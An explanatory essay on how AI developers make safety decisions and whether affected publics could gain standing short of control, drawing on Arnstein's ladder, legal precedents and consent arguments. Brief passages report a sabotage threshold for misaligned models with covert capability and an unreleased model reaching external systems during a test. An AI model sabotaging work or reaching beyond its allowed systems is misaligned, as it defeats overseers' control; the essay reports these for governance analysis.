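# Public and affected-community participation in AI developers' safety governance

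## How AI developers make safety decisions, and who takes part

Public and affected-community participation in AI safety governance means giving people outside an AI company some part in its decisions about the risks of its models. It mainly concerns the affected public, the people who bear the consequences of a developer's decisions whether or not they use its products. Developers currently make the final decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, each judge for themselves when a model is safe enough to train, use internally and release.

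All three have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, what safeguards those capabilities call for, and who decides. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Twelve developers had one before the latest round of revisions, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks began as self-regulation, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, as the research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

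### From capability test to release decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, is a useful example because it sets out most of the steps in the company's safety decisions. The process starts with four capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it needed stronger protection. The first covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The second covers models that can replace the world-class specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make a new chemical or biological weapon. The third covers AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for subterfuge to commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers systems that automate research, particularly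 AI research.

Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans for each threshold. For known weapons, these include classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), access controls, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic also lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Those recommendations are more demanding, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", whereas earlier versions of the policy required it to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time.

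Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is rarely a simple measurement. For example, Anthropic will count its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two normal years of progress within one. If the computing power behind a model triples in a normal year and the algorithms become three times as efficient, the gain is ninefold. A year at double pace would then bring roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

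Informed people disagreed even with a definition that tight. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR examined non-public data as an external reviewer, an outside expert or organisation given such information to assess a developer's safety claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report, although most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards "not yet". On November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold after all, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had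 observed in current ones. Some of those forecasts remain confidential, so outsiders who wanted to contest the decision in either direction could not see all the numbers behind it.

Anthropic includes the test results in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months with some passages removed. The report covers the threats the company considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains, and Anthropic has to explain in it whether, and why, the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August reads like a long structured argument. It makes eight numbered claims about the danger of sabotage by misaligned models (models with goals their developers did not intend), beginning with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it has a section on how the argument could fail.

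Anthropic's policy sets a fixed order for drafting and approving the report. Staff experts assess the risks and write it. Colleagues look for weak points, and the company will "usually" also consult trusted outsiders with relevant expertise. The report and feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the training or release plans that follow from it. After they decide, the company promptly informs the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees charged with holding the company to its public mission.

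The one exception arises when Anthropic concludes that AI systems across the industry pose a high absolute risk but still wants to go ahead because its own models add relatively little to the risk from rivals' models. If this comparison, which the company calls marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and the steps it took to warn the public and press for regulation. Outsiders would have most reason to object in this case, since the company would be conceding that the overall danger is high, but the additional check comes from two bodies within Anthropic's own governance.

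Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports, so not every release waits for one. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual decisions. If Anthropic determines that a model already deployed internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It discusses other internal deployments in the next Risk Report, including whether they still appear reasonable. The public therefore learns of some decisions only once the model is in use.

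### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the same steps, but different people make the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, whom OpenAI's top management appoints for one-year terms, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including the decision to accept the remaining risk. Management can also act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board may review decisions, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI's board can therefore step in at any point but is never required to vote, while Anthropic's board must vote in one defined situation.

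OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards for Critical capabilities, and it committed to halting development until it had specified them. In August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI decided both that Astra met the threshold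 and which safeguards would satisfy it.

Google DeepMind gives less detail about who makes safety decisions. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the familiar pattern of matching mitigations to capability levels for severe risks, and adds a section on governance. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates the update an improvement overall but calls the new section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

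### Three decisions an outsider might want a say in

Having a say in AI safety can mean at least three things, and the frameworks cover only part of this. One is having a say in how a model behaves by default, including what it refuses, how it handles contested political subjects, and whose wishes prevail when a business that has built on the model and that business's customer want different things. Developers set this down in documents on model behaviour. OpenAI has published versions of its Model Spec since May 2024. Anthropic has a constitution for its model, Claude, which describes the character and priorities the company wants the model to have and is used in training. Such documents are partly a target for training and partly a public statement that anyone can compare with what the model actually does. They change often, and people can form a view on them without a laboratory.

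Developers decide separately, in their safety frameworks, how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. This decision combines a technical estimate, such as how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen, with a judgment about how much of that risk the model's benefits justify. Biologists have no special authority on that judgment. The company also decides which harms to consider. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a capability most closely only if the capability could also cause harm that is immediate or cannot be remedied. This excludes harms that build up slowly and can be remedied, however many people they affect.

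The line between these two kinds of decision shifts. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the risk did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left it to the Model Spec and the company's rules against political campaigning and lobbying. Yet harmful manipulation is one of four risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to comply with California and EU law. In that document, severe harm starts at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. An outsider concerned about manipulation would have to work out which document, and so which decision-makers, to address.

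Developers also decide how fast to build new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable but argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the present stretch safely. Anthropic then set its own limits. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, it put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and the company alone decides whether to extend its 14-day wait.

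In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### The public in the framework texts

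Under Anthropic's policy, the public receives the Risk Reports, a notice wherever the company has cut something, usually with a brief reason, and each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect. The outsiders with an active role are specialists: trusted experts who may comment on a draft, external reviewers with significant experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, a third party that checks each year whether the company followed its own procedures, and people who look for security flaws. The channel for reporting breaches of the policy is for staff. The policy contains no procedure for members of the public, or groups that a decision would affect, to comment on a draft, obtain a reply or ask for a delay. The closest it comes is an instruction to external reviewers to judge whether the cuts strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and "society's interest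 in transparency", which makes the reviewers proxies for a group that did not choose them. The August Risk Report includes a section by the company's own model, headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", but the policy does not provide for lay people to contribute a review.

The "Transparency and external participation" section of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers public disclosure of test results, outside testing of capabilities, outside stress-testing of safeguards, and independent expert opinions for the Safety Advisory Group. It provides for participation only by experts, and mostly when OpenAI deems it warranted. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI goes slightly further, saying that it "may" seek input from experts "and other stakeholders", but it does not define the stakeholders or commit to seeking any input. The same document lists ordinary users' support tickets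 and report forms among the ways OpenAI can detect a safety incident.

In the summary of its framework, Google DeepMind commits to involving "external parties" to inform its approach "where required or appropriate". The summary does not indicate who those parties might be, and unless the law requires their involvement, the company decides whether it is appropriate.

Outsiders have still had some effect informally. After the February 2026 rewrite, readers pointed out two places where Anthropic's language was unclear, including the definition of the automated-research threshold. Anthropic was not obliged to respond, but it revised both in its April update and said that neither revision significantly changed the substance (Anthropic, 2026).

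Investors were better informed about Anthropic's automated-research threshold. The company stated in an amended prospectus, the document that securities law requires of a company selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

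## What it means to have standing without having control

Outsiders have standing in a company's decision when they have a recognised right to take part in it and the company would face consequences for ignoring that right, such as lost sales, public embarrassment or a defeat in court. The right might be to information, a reasoned reply, a review or a delay. Lawyers use "standing" more narrowly, for the right to bring a particular case. Control is the power to make the final decision, which developers now keep for themselves.

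Being heard requires much less than standing. A developer that surveys ten thousand people about its model has heard them, even if it does nothing with their answers. Representation depends on who takes part, whatever powers they have. A panel drawn by lot may closely match the country on age and region but have no rights, while one person whose voice a model can imitate might have a right to a written answer without representing anyone else.

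A veto is a share of control because its holder can permanently stop a decision, even though they cannot choose what the company does instead. In the one situation where Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report, each has a veto. What standing consists of is a separate question from who outside a company deserves it.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale of participation comes from American city planning. In the late 1960s the federal Model Cities programme sent money for poor neighbourhoods through city halls, on the understanding that residents would have some access to the decisions. Sherry Arnstein, who had been the programme's chief adviser on citizen participation, ranked eight kinds of participation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by how much power residents had over the final plan.

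Arnstein did not count the two lowest rungs of her ladder, manipulation and therapy, as participation. Manipulation covers advisory committees that officials use to win over the members. Therapy treats the participants as the problem. In her example, a doctor at a Pennsylvania hospital sent a seriously ill baby home with instructions to feed it sugar water, and the baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local antipoverty agency, its board invited him to child-care sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital.

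She called the next three rungs tokenism. In informing, officials give residents information but get none back. Consultation asks residents for their opinions, through surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings, with no assurance that anyone will act on the answers. Placation gives residents a few seats or an advisory role, but officials still judge whether their advice is legitimate or feasible.

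The top three rungs of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation are degrees of citizen power. In a partnership, residents and officials share the planning under ground rules that neither side can change alone. Delegated power gives residents a majority of the seats, or a veto, in a particular programme. With citizen control, residents run the programme and negotiate the terms on which outsiders may change it.

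Arnstein admitted that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither officials nor residents are a single bloc. Her ladder also doesn't separate influence from standing, though people can have one without the other. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. Residents explained that those stores gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a cheque, and the two sides agreed to create new credit institutions instead. The residents changed the plan from the consultation rung, but they had no right that would have made them harder to ignore, so other planners could have gone ahead with the classes.

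### Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more recent scale specifically for AI organisations, modelled on the levels of automation that engineers use for self-driving cars. It starts from a "unilateral authority", a body that can decide within some domain without needing anyone's approval, and grades how much of that power the body hands to a democratic process such as a citizens' assembly.

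| Level | What the democratic process does | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Decide alone |
| L1 | Makes recommendations on a question the company chose | Interpret, adopt or drop them |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision that takes effect by default | Amend or veto it, but only through a procedure or criteria it set beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Refuse only what a pre-established process finds infeasible |
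| L4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a stated condition arises | The same as at L3, without choosing when the process starts |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run, through a system of checks and balances | No longer hold the final say in that domain |

If a panel is considering how far an AI system may go in trying to persuade people, at L1 it recommends rules and the company decides what to do with them. At L2 the panel's rules take effect unless the company vetoes them through a procedure it committed to in advance. At L4 a binding process might begin whenever a new model is due for deployment. A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which a sample of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model, at about L1. They add that it could have reached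 L2 if Anthropic had fixed beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the principles.

Control passes to outsiders at L3. Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend aiming for the highest possible level, because a company can bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were uninformed, unrepresentative or open to manipulation. They therefore separately assess the quality of the process, whether the company has committed itself to the outcome, and whether it has the legal and technical means to bind itself.

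Standing without control is L2 on this scale, where the company can refuse but must follow its own published procedure to do so. The scale can also miss it. A panel that could read the test results, demand a written answer and delay a release for a month would probably still count as L1, because its conclusions would only inform the company's decision. *To be truly participative*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly distinguishes "consultative engagement", which informs other people's decisions, from "governance authority", which is binding. The essay cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which consulted people on narrow details of implementation. A company that wants to offer more than this but keep the final say needs to know what lies between consultation and binding authority.

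### Eight rights between comment and veto

The mildest form of standing is notice before a decision. The company tells people what it intends to do while it can still change its plans, so it gives up the option of announcing a decision already made. Giving notice may also reveal those plans to competitors. Timing matters because, as Arnstein observed, people who are informed late in planning have little chance to affect the plan. Even a legal right to notice can have wide gaps. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that federal agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal for public comment.

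Access to evidence means seeing the test results and risk estimates behind a decision. The company gives up some confidentiality and loses the advantage of being the only party able to interpret the results. Results on biological weapons would be dangerous to publish, so participants would sometimes have to keep what they see secret. They may also need a budget for experts to help them interpret the evidence. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black residents asked why the city planned four small playgrounds for the white district of their neighbourhood and two for theirs. An official replied with a long technical account of land costs that most of the residents could not follow, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers thought the city could have afforded a fairer one.

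A right to set the agenda lets outsiders raise questions that the company must consider, so the company can no longer keep a subject from being discussed. Surveys in the 1960s repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds, but Arnstein pointed out that most of the mothers did not know a free health plan was an option. A panel asked only how a model should word its refusals is similarly limited if its concern is the model's release.

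If outsiders have a right to a reasoned written reply, the company must answer their significant objections and explain its decision in light of them. Its replies create a record that critics can compare with its later conduct. If outsiders have a right to publish a dissent, the company can lose the appearance of agreement, because advertising a panel's participation is awkward when the panel's objection is on the same web page.

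A right to trigger an outside review means the company no longer decides when its evidence is reexamined, and perhaps no longer decides who reexamines it. If the reviewer's verdict binds the company, the right goes beyond triggering a review, because it gives the reviewer a veto.

A right of delay lets its holders slow a company down, which for an AI developer means losing sales and possibly its lead over rivals. Mushkani (2026) comes close to proposing such a right in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*. His "Capability Vouchers" would let authorised community representatives request, restrict or pause particular functions of an AI system. The pause would apply within the organisation that has adopted the system, such as a city planning department, so it would not delay the developer's release. The scheme is still a design, and he has tested little more than whether its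 record-keeping format works.

A right of appeal lets outsiders take a company's decision to another body, which can send it back for the company to decide again. The company's decision is no longer final, but the company keeps control unless the appeal body can replace the decision with its own.

Some AI companies and neighbouring industries have already set up bodies that hold a few of these rights, though seldom many of them together.

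### The argument that a company can grant standing and keep control

The case for these intermediate rights rests on a short argument:

1. A company controls a decision if, when the procedure is over, it can still choose any of the options it had at the start.
2. Outsiders have standing in that decision if they hold a recognised right that the company cannot ignore at no cost.
3. Some rights make it costly to ignore their holders and still leave the company all its options at the end.
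4. Therefore a company can give outsiders standing and keep control.

The argument is valid, and the first two premises are definitions. One could object to the definition of control by arguing that a company has less control once someone else can make an option more expensive. In that sense, taxes and insurers also reduce a company's control. The definition allows outsiders to have a great deal of influence, which is the purpose of giving them standing.

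Premise 3 is the one that needs defending, and a right can fail to fit it in two ways. First, it may take options away from the company. A long enough delay, for example, amounts to a veto, because a model that would have led the field in March may be worth little in December. Second, the company may be able to ignore the right without consequence, either because it can abolish the right just before it becomes inconvenient or because nobody notices a breach. The argument works only if at least one right avoids both faults.

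### Arnstein's objection

Arnstein would have doubted that standing without control means much, at least where the powerful side designs the scheme. On her account, people who can only advise have no "muscle". A company panel that advises while management decides looks like placation, the top rung of what she calls tokenism. It may even do harm, since such participation "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered" when only some of them could benefit.

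Her own evidence is more favourable to standing than this suggests. Philadelphia wrote a Model Cities funding application of more than 400 pages and presented it to community leaders at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened a neighbourhood protest unless they had time to review it. They then rewrote the section on participation, and the city submitted their version word for word. The residents' organisation obtained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own organisers, planners and other technical staff. The city agency could not submit a plan to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences. Federal law still gave the council the final veto.

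Arnstein put Philadelphia on the partnership rung of her ladder, in the part she called citizen power, even though the residents did not have the last word. They could hold up a plan with no time limit, which gave them something close to a veto over the agency's staff but not over the council. In a company, the equivalent would be a panel that staff had to satisfy before a release proposal reached the chief executive, who could still reject what the panel and staff had agreed.

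Arnstein's objection still holds on where the rights come from and who can alter them. She defined partnership as requiring ground rules that are "not subject to unilateral change". A developer's safety framework has no such protection, and Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. When Arnstein wrote, only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities had reached any significant sharing of power, and in all but one of those, residents had won it through angry demands. She would have considered a right that a company offers unprompted, and can withdraw, a poor substitute for partnership.

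### Governments that must answer without obeying

Courts and regulators have long worked with a duty to respond that does not include a duty to agree. When a US federal agency makes a rule by the usual procedure, it must publish a proposal, let interested people comment, and consider and respond to significant comments, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015). The agency need not agree with a commenter or make the requested change, as the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, notes in its account of the process.

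In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court halted a rule because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not answered a question raised in public comments. The rule was a single plan to cut ozone pollution in 23 states. The EPA chose the controls by finding the point beyond which extra spending would bring little extra improvement across all 23 states together. Commenters asked whether that calculation would still hold if some states dropped out. The EPA added a clause saying that the plan would continue for whichever states remained. Lower courts then kept the plan from applying in 12 states, which accounted for more than 70% of the emissions it had targeted.

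The justices voted five to four to pause enforcement, while the case continued, against the states and companies that had asked for relief. The clause proved that the EPA knew of the problem, but "awareness is not itself an explanation", Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority. The justices repeated that a court may not substitute its own judgment for an agency's. They accepted that a good explanation might exist, but objected that the rule did not include it.

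The EPA case is a fairly encouraging precedent for a company considering whether to give people a right to a reasoned reply. The agency kept the power to choose its policy, but lost time because it had not defended one part of it. The case is less encouraging for affected people, because the winners included pipeline, paper and steel interests with the lawyers to press a technical point, and the losers included downwind residents who would have breathed cleaner air. Justice Barrett, dissenting with three colleagues, thought that the EPA's method did not appear to depend on the number of states. A right to an answer is most useful to people who can write a detailed objection, so poorer groups may need help to use it.

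In a dispute over logging on land claimed by the Haida, an Indigenous people of the Pacific coast, the Supreme Court of Canada (2004) held that the government must consult Indigenous groups even before they have proved a claim to the land. How much consultation it owes depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the potential harm. If the claim is weak or the likely harm minor, the government may only have to give notice, disclose information and discuss the group's concerns. If the claim is strong and the harm could be serious and beyond compensation, the group may be entitled to make submissions, take a formal part in the decision-making and receive written reasons showing how its concerns affected the outcome. The government must intend to substantially address those concerns, but it has "no duty to agree", and a group with an unproven claim has no veto.

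The Trans Mountain pipeline expansion, from near Edmonton to the coast of British Columbia, tested how much standing without control is worth. Canada's cabinet approved it in November 2016. In 2018 the Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval, partly because the government had not consulted First Nations adequately, according to the Centre for First Nations Governance's *Coldwater First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General) 2020 FCA 34*. The government consulted again and reapproved the project with extra conditions. One condition responded to the Coldwater First Nation's fears for its drinking water by requiring the company to justify its route to the regulator with local groundwater data. The first approval had not required this, as the law firm Fasken noted in *Second round of consultation sufficient for Trans Mountain pipeline to proceed* (2020).

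The Federal Court of Appeal (2020) upheld this second approval more than three years after the first. The law firm Bennett Jones reported in *Federal Court of Appeal Dismisses Challenge to GIC Approval* that the court called the new consultation "anything but a rubber-stamping exercise" and said opponents could not use the process tactically to veto a project. When the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal, Chief Leah George-Wilson said the outcome reduced consultation to "a purely procedural requirement" (Indigenous Watchdog).

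Both descriptions seem fair. Coldwater gained a condition it would not otherwise have had, while the nations that opposed the pipeline did not stop it. Standing suits people whose objections a change to the plan could meet. Someone who thinks a certain AI model should never exist would get a hearing and some delay, but the developer would probably still build it.

These precedents also have a limit when the decision-maker is a company. In the Haida case, a lower court held that Weyerhaeuser, the forestry firm with the logging licence, also owed the Haida a duty to consult. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that ruling because the duty came from the government's assumption of sovereignty over the land. The American duty to answer comments likewise falls on agencies. An AI company that wants a similar duty has to adopt it voluntarily.

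### One objection under five sets of rights

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a voice model that it expects to earn $400 million, and each day of delay would permanently cost it $2 million. A panel of 20 people, some of whom have lost money to telephone fraud, objects that criminals will use the model to imitate their victims' relatives. The panel would be satisfied if the model copied a voice only after receiving the speaker's recorded consent. This check would cost $8 million and take six days, for a total of $20 million if the launch has to wait. Some panel members would prefer the developer to remove voice copying altogether, which would cost $90 million. The developer sees no commercial reason to do either.

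| What the panel holds | Cost to the company of releasing unchanged | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A right to comment | Nothing | Release unchanged |
| Three weeks' notice and access to the test results | Nothing | Release unchanged, unless the panel spots something the company had missed |
| A reasoned reply and a published dissent | $5 million in staff time and lost customers | Release unchanged, with the company's reasons on record |
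| A 30-day delay, and no other right | $60 million | Consent check added |
| A veto | $400 million | Consent check added, and voice copying removed if the panel insists |

With notice, the company could build the check before launch day, which would cut its cost from $20 million to $8 million. Refusing would still cost less, since it costs nothing in this case and $5 million of embarrassment in the next row. A company with a more sensitive reputation might give way in the latter case.

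The right of delay works differently because the panel does not have to persuade the company of anything. Waiting thirty days at $2 million a day costs the company $60 million, so it saves money by making any cheaper change that satisfies the panel. The consent check saves it $40 million compared with waiting. Removing voice copying would cost $90 million, so if the panel holds out for that, the company waits, loses $60 million and releases the model as planned on the 31st day. The company keeps control throughout, but the panel can still get a worthwhile change if it is willing to settle for one that costs less than the delay.

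On the same figures, a 200-day delay would lose the company the entire $400 million, so a panel that could renew its 30-day hold seven times could in effect veto the model. A right meant to leave the company in control therefore needs a limit on the total delay. It probably also needs stated grounds, because the panel could otherwise use the threat of delay for purposes unrelated to safety. If it asked for a $50 million donation to a favourite charity, for example, paying would cost the company less than a 30-day hold.

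The hold's effect also depends on when the 30 days start. If they start with the company's first notice, and the company gives that notice 30 days before launch, the hold expires on launch day and delays nothing. The panel then has a month's warning but no leverage. It has both if the 30 days start only when the company makes its final decision.

All of this assumes that the company honours the delay. If breaking its promise would cost only $15 million in bad publicity, the company would lose less by breaking it than by spending $20 million on the consent check, so the panel would need a way to enforce the promise.

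## Why affected people should have a say, and who counts as affected

A company that grants a right of delay has to decide who will hold it. For the hypothetical voice-model panel, people who had lost money to telephone fraud seem an obvious choice. The relatives whose voices criminals would copy and the customers who want the feature also have a stake, and anyone with a telephone could be the next victim. Which of them belong on the panel depends on why outsiders deserve a say. The four main reasons are people's consent to risk, their knowledge of harm, the legitimacy of the decision, and the company's interest in trust, and each leads to a different choice of members.

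### Consent to imposed risk

The argument from consent runs as follows:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk without their agreement.
2. Developers of the most capable models expose people to serious risks.
3. Most of those people have not agreed.
4. Therefore developers need the agreement of the people they expose, or something that can stand in for it.

Expert opinion supports premise 2. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. They thought users and the general public were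 the most vulnerable, and developers and governing bodies the most responsible for preventing the harm. The figures are averages of personal estimates, and either a million deaths or losses above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so a purely financial crash would qualify. Still, even a far smaller chance of a million deaths would be a serious risk.

Premise 1 is too strong. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small risk of death without asking them. Most people accept this because they both drive and walk, because drivers carry insurance, and because pedestrians can vote for the legislators who set speed limits. So the premise should require either the exposed people's agreement or fair rules that they helped make. The argument still holds with that change, since few such rules yet limit what a developer may release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently said that "the world should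 accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

Consent to AI releases has to be collective to be workable. If each person could refuse, as a hospital patient can, one refusal among eight billion people would stop any release. Collective consent means that some people will bear a risk they voted against.

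Affected people also need a say after a decision is made. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for public reporting of AI harms on the grounds that citizens can revoke their consent to a government as well as give it. Revoking consent works when a chatbot gives bad advice, because the company can change the chatbot, but it would achieve very little after an engineered pandemic has begun.

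Under the consent argument, therefore, everyone exposed to the risk counts as affected, including children, people who have never used an AI system, and people in countries where the developer does no business.

### Knowledge of harm

People who have lived through a harm often know things about it that the developer does not, and a developer that lacks this knowledge will make worse decisions. If both claims are true, the developer should at least listen to these people.

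de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, offer some evidence for the first premise. They studied software that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to help judge who qualifies for welfare benefits. The city describes the software in a public register of its algorithms. The researchers asked eight people, drawn from the city's staff, civil society organisations and ombudsmen (officials who mediate between citizens and the city), to map how the whole system worked. The maps pointed to hazards that nobody could have found from the register alone, including the wrongful denial of benefits, software that gradually performs worse, and claimants with no means of contesting a mistake.

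None of the eight took part as a claimant. The study therefore supports the claim that people close to a harm can see what official documents miss, but it cannot show whether claimants would have seen more. It is also very small.

This reason for participation is narrower than consent. It applies to people with direct experience, or those who work closely with them, and gives them a claim to be heard on the matters they know about, but not to decide them. The argument would no longer hold if the company could learn the same things from its own records, which is perhaps why participants rarely like it as the only reason for their invitation.

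### Legitimacy

Some decisions have no answer that an expert could look up. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine this problem for the values that developers build into AI systems. The argument also fits the question of how much catastrophic risk a model's benefits can justify:

1. Reasonable people disagree about how an AI system should behave and how much risk is acceptable.
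2. Nobody can prove that their own answer is the correct one.
3. A developer that acts on its own answer therefore imposes it on people to whom it cannot justify it.
4. If those people take part in choosing the answer on fair terms, the choice has a political justification in place of the missing proof.

Steingrüber and Baum think the argument works best as a complaint about coercion. They say its defenders must show that a developer's choice of values can coerce people, that this coercion is illegitimate, that a democratic process would fix it, and that an expert-led process could not. The first claim seems to me the hardest to show for ordinary chatbots, because someone who dislikes one company's model can switch to another or use none.

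 Nobody can opt out of a pandemic, so the complaint is stronger when it concerns catastrophic risk.

When everyone has an equal claim to a say but they cannot all discuss the issue together, a representative sample is the natural choice. It should include people with no special knowledge or grievance, because it is meant to reproduce the whole population's disagreements in a group small enough to hold a discussion.

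### The company's interest in trust

The last reason is the company's self-interest. Developers depend on other people for business, investment, building permits and tolerable laws, and people who distrust a company may withhold them. If giving people a say in decisions earns their trust, the company benefits.

Many Americans don't trust AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 3% had a lot. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought that rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% mainly to protect the public.

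This argument favours people who can hurt the company. Customers can cancel, investors can sell, and county voters can turn against officials who approve a data centre. A farmer in a country with no access to the model can do none of these things, though a pandemic would affect the farmer too. Investors have already benefited, since they learned about Anthropic's automated-research threshold from its prospectus.

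A company can also gain trust without giving up anything. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, describe an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People rated the process as fairer once they could discuss the division and change it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that these groups may have seen that the algorithm had already found the best division. If not, the chance to speak was enough to satisfy them, and a company interested only in trust would have no reason to offer more.

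### The all-affected principle

In political theory, the all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, find the idea that people affected by a decision should have a say in it in a Roman legal maxim, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its modern form, applied it to governments, but many theorists now extend it to companies and even individuals. Fung and Gray illustrate why with a novel in which a Texan billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get milder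 weather and others get worse storms, but their people can't vote in Texas. A developer deciding whether to release a model that could help someone engineer a pandemic is in a similar position, except that the harm would be possible rather than certain.

Deciding who counts as affected is difficult because nobody can identify the people a decision actually affects until someone has made it, as the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). If the developer in the earlier example releases its voice model unchanged, the affected people will include fraud victims. If it adds a consent check, many of those people will not be defrauded, so who gets to vote would depend on the result of the vote.

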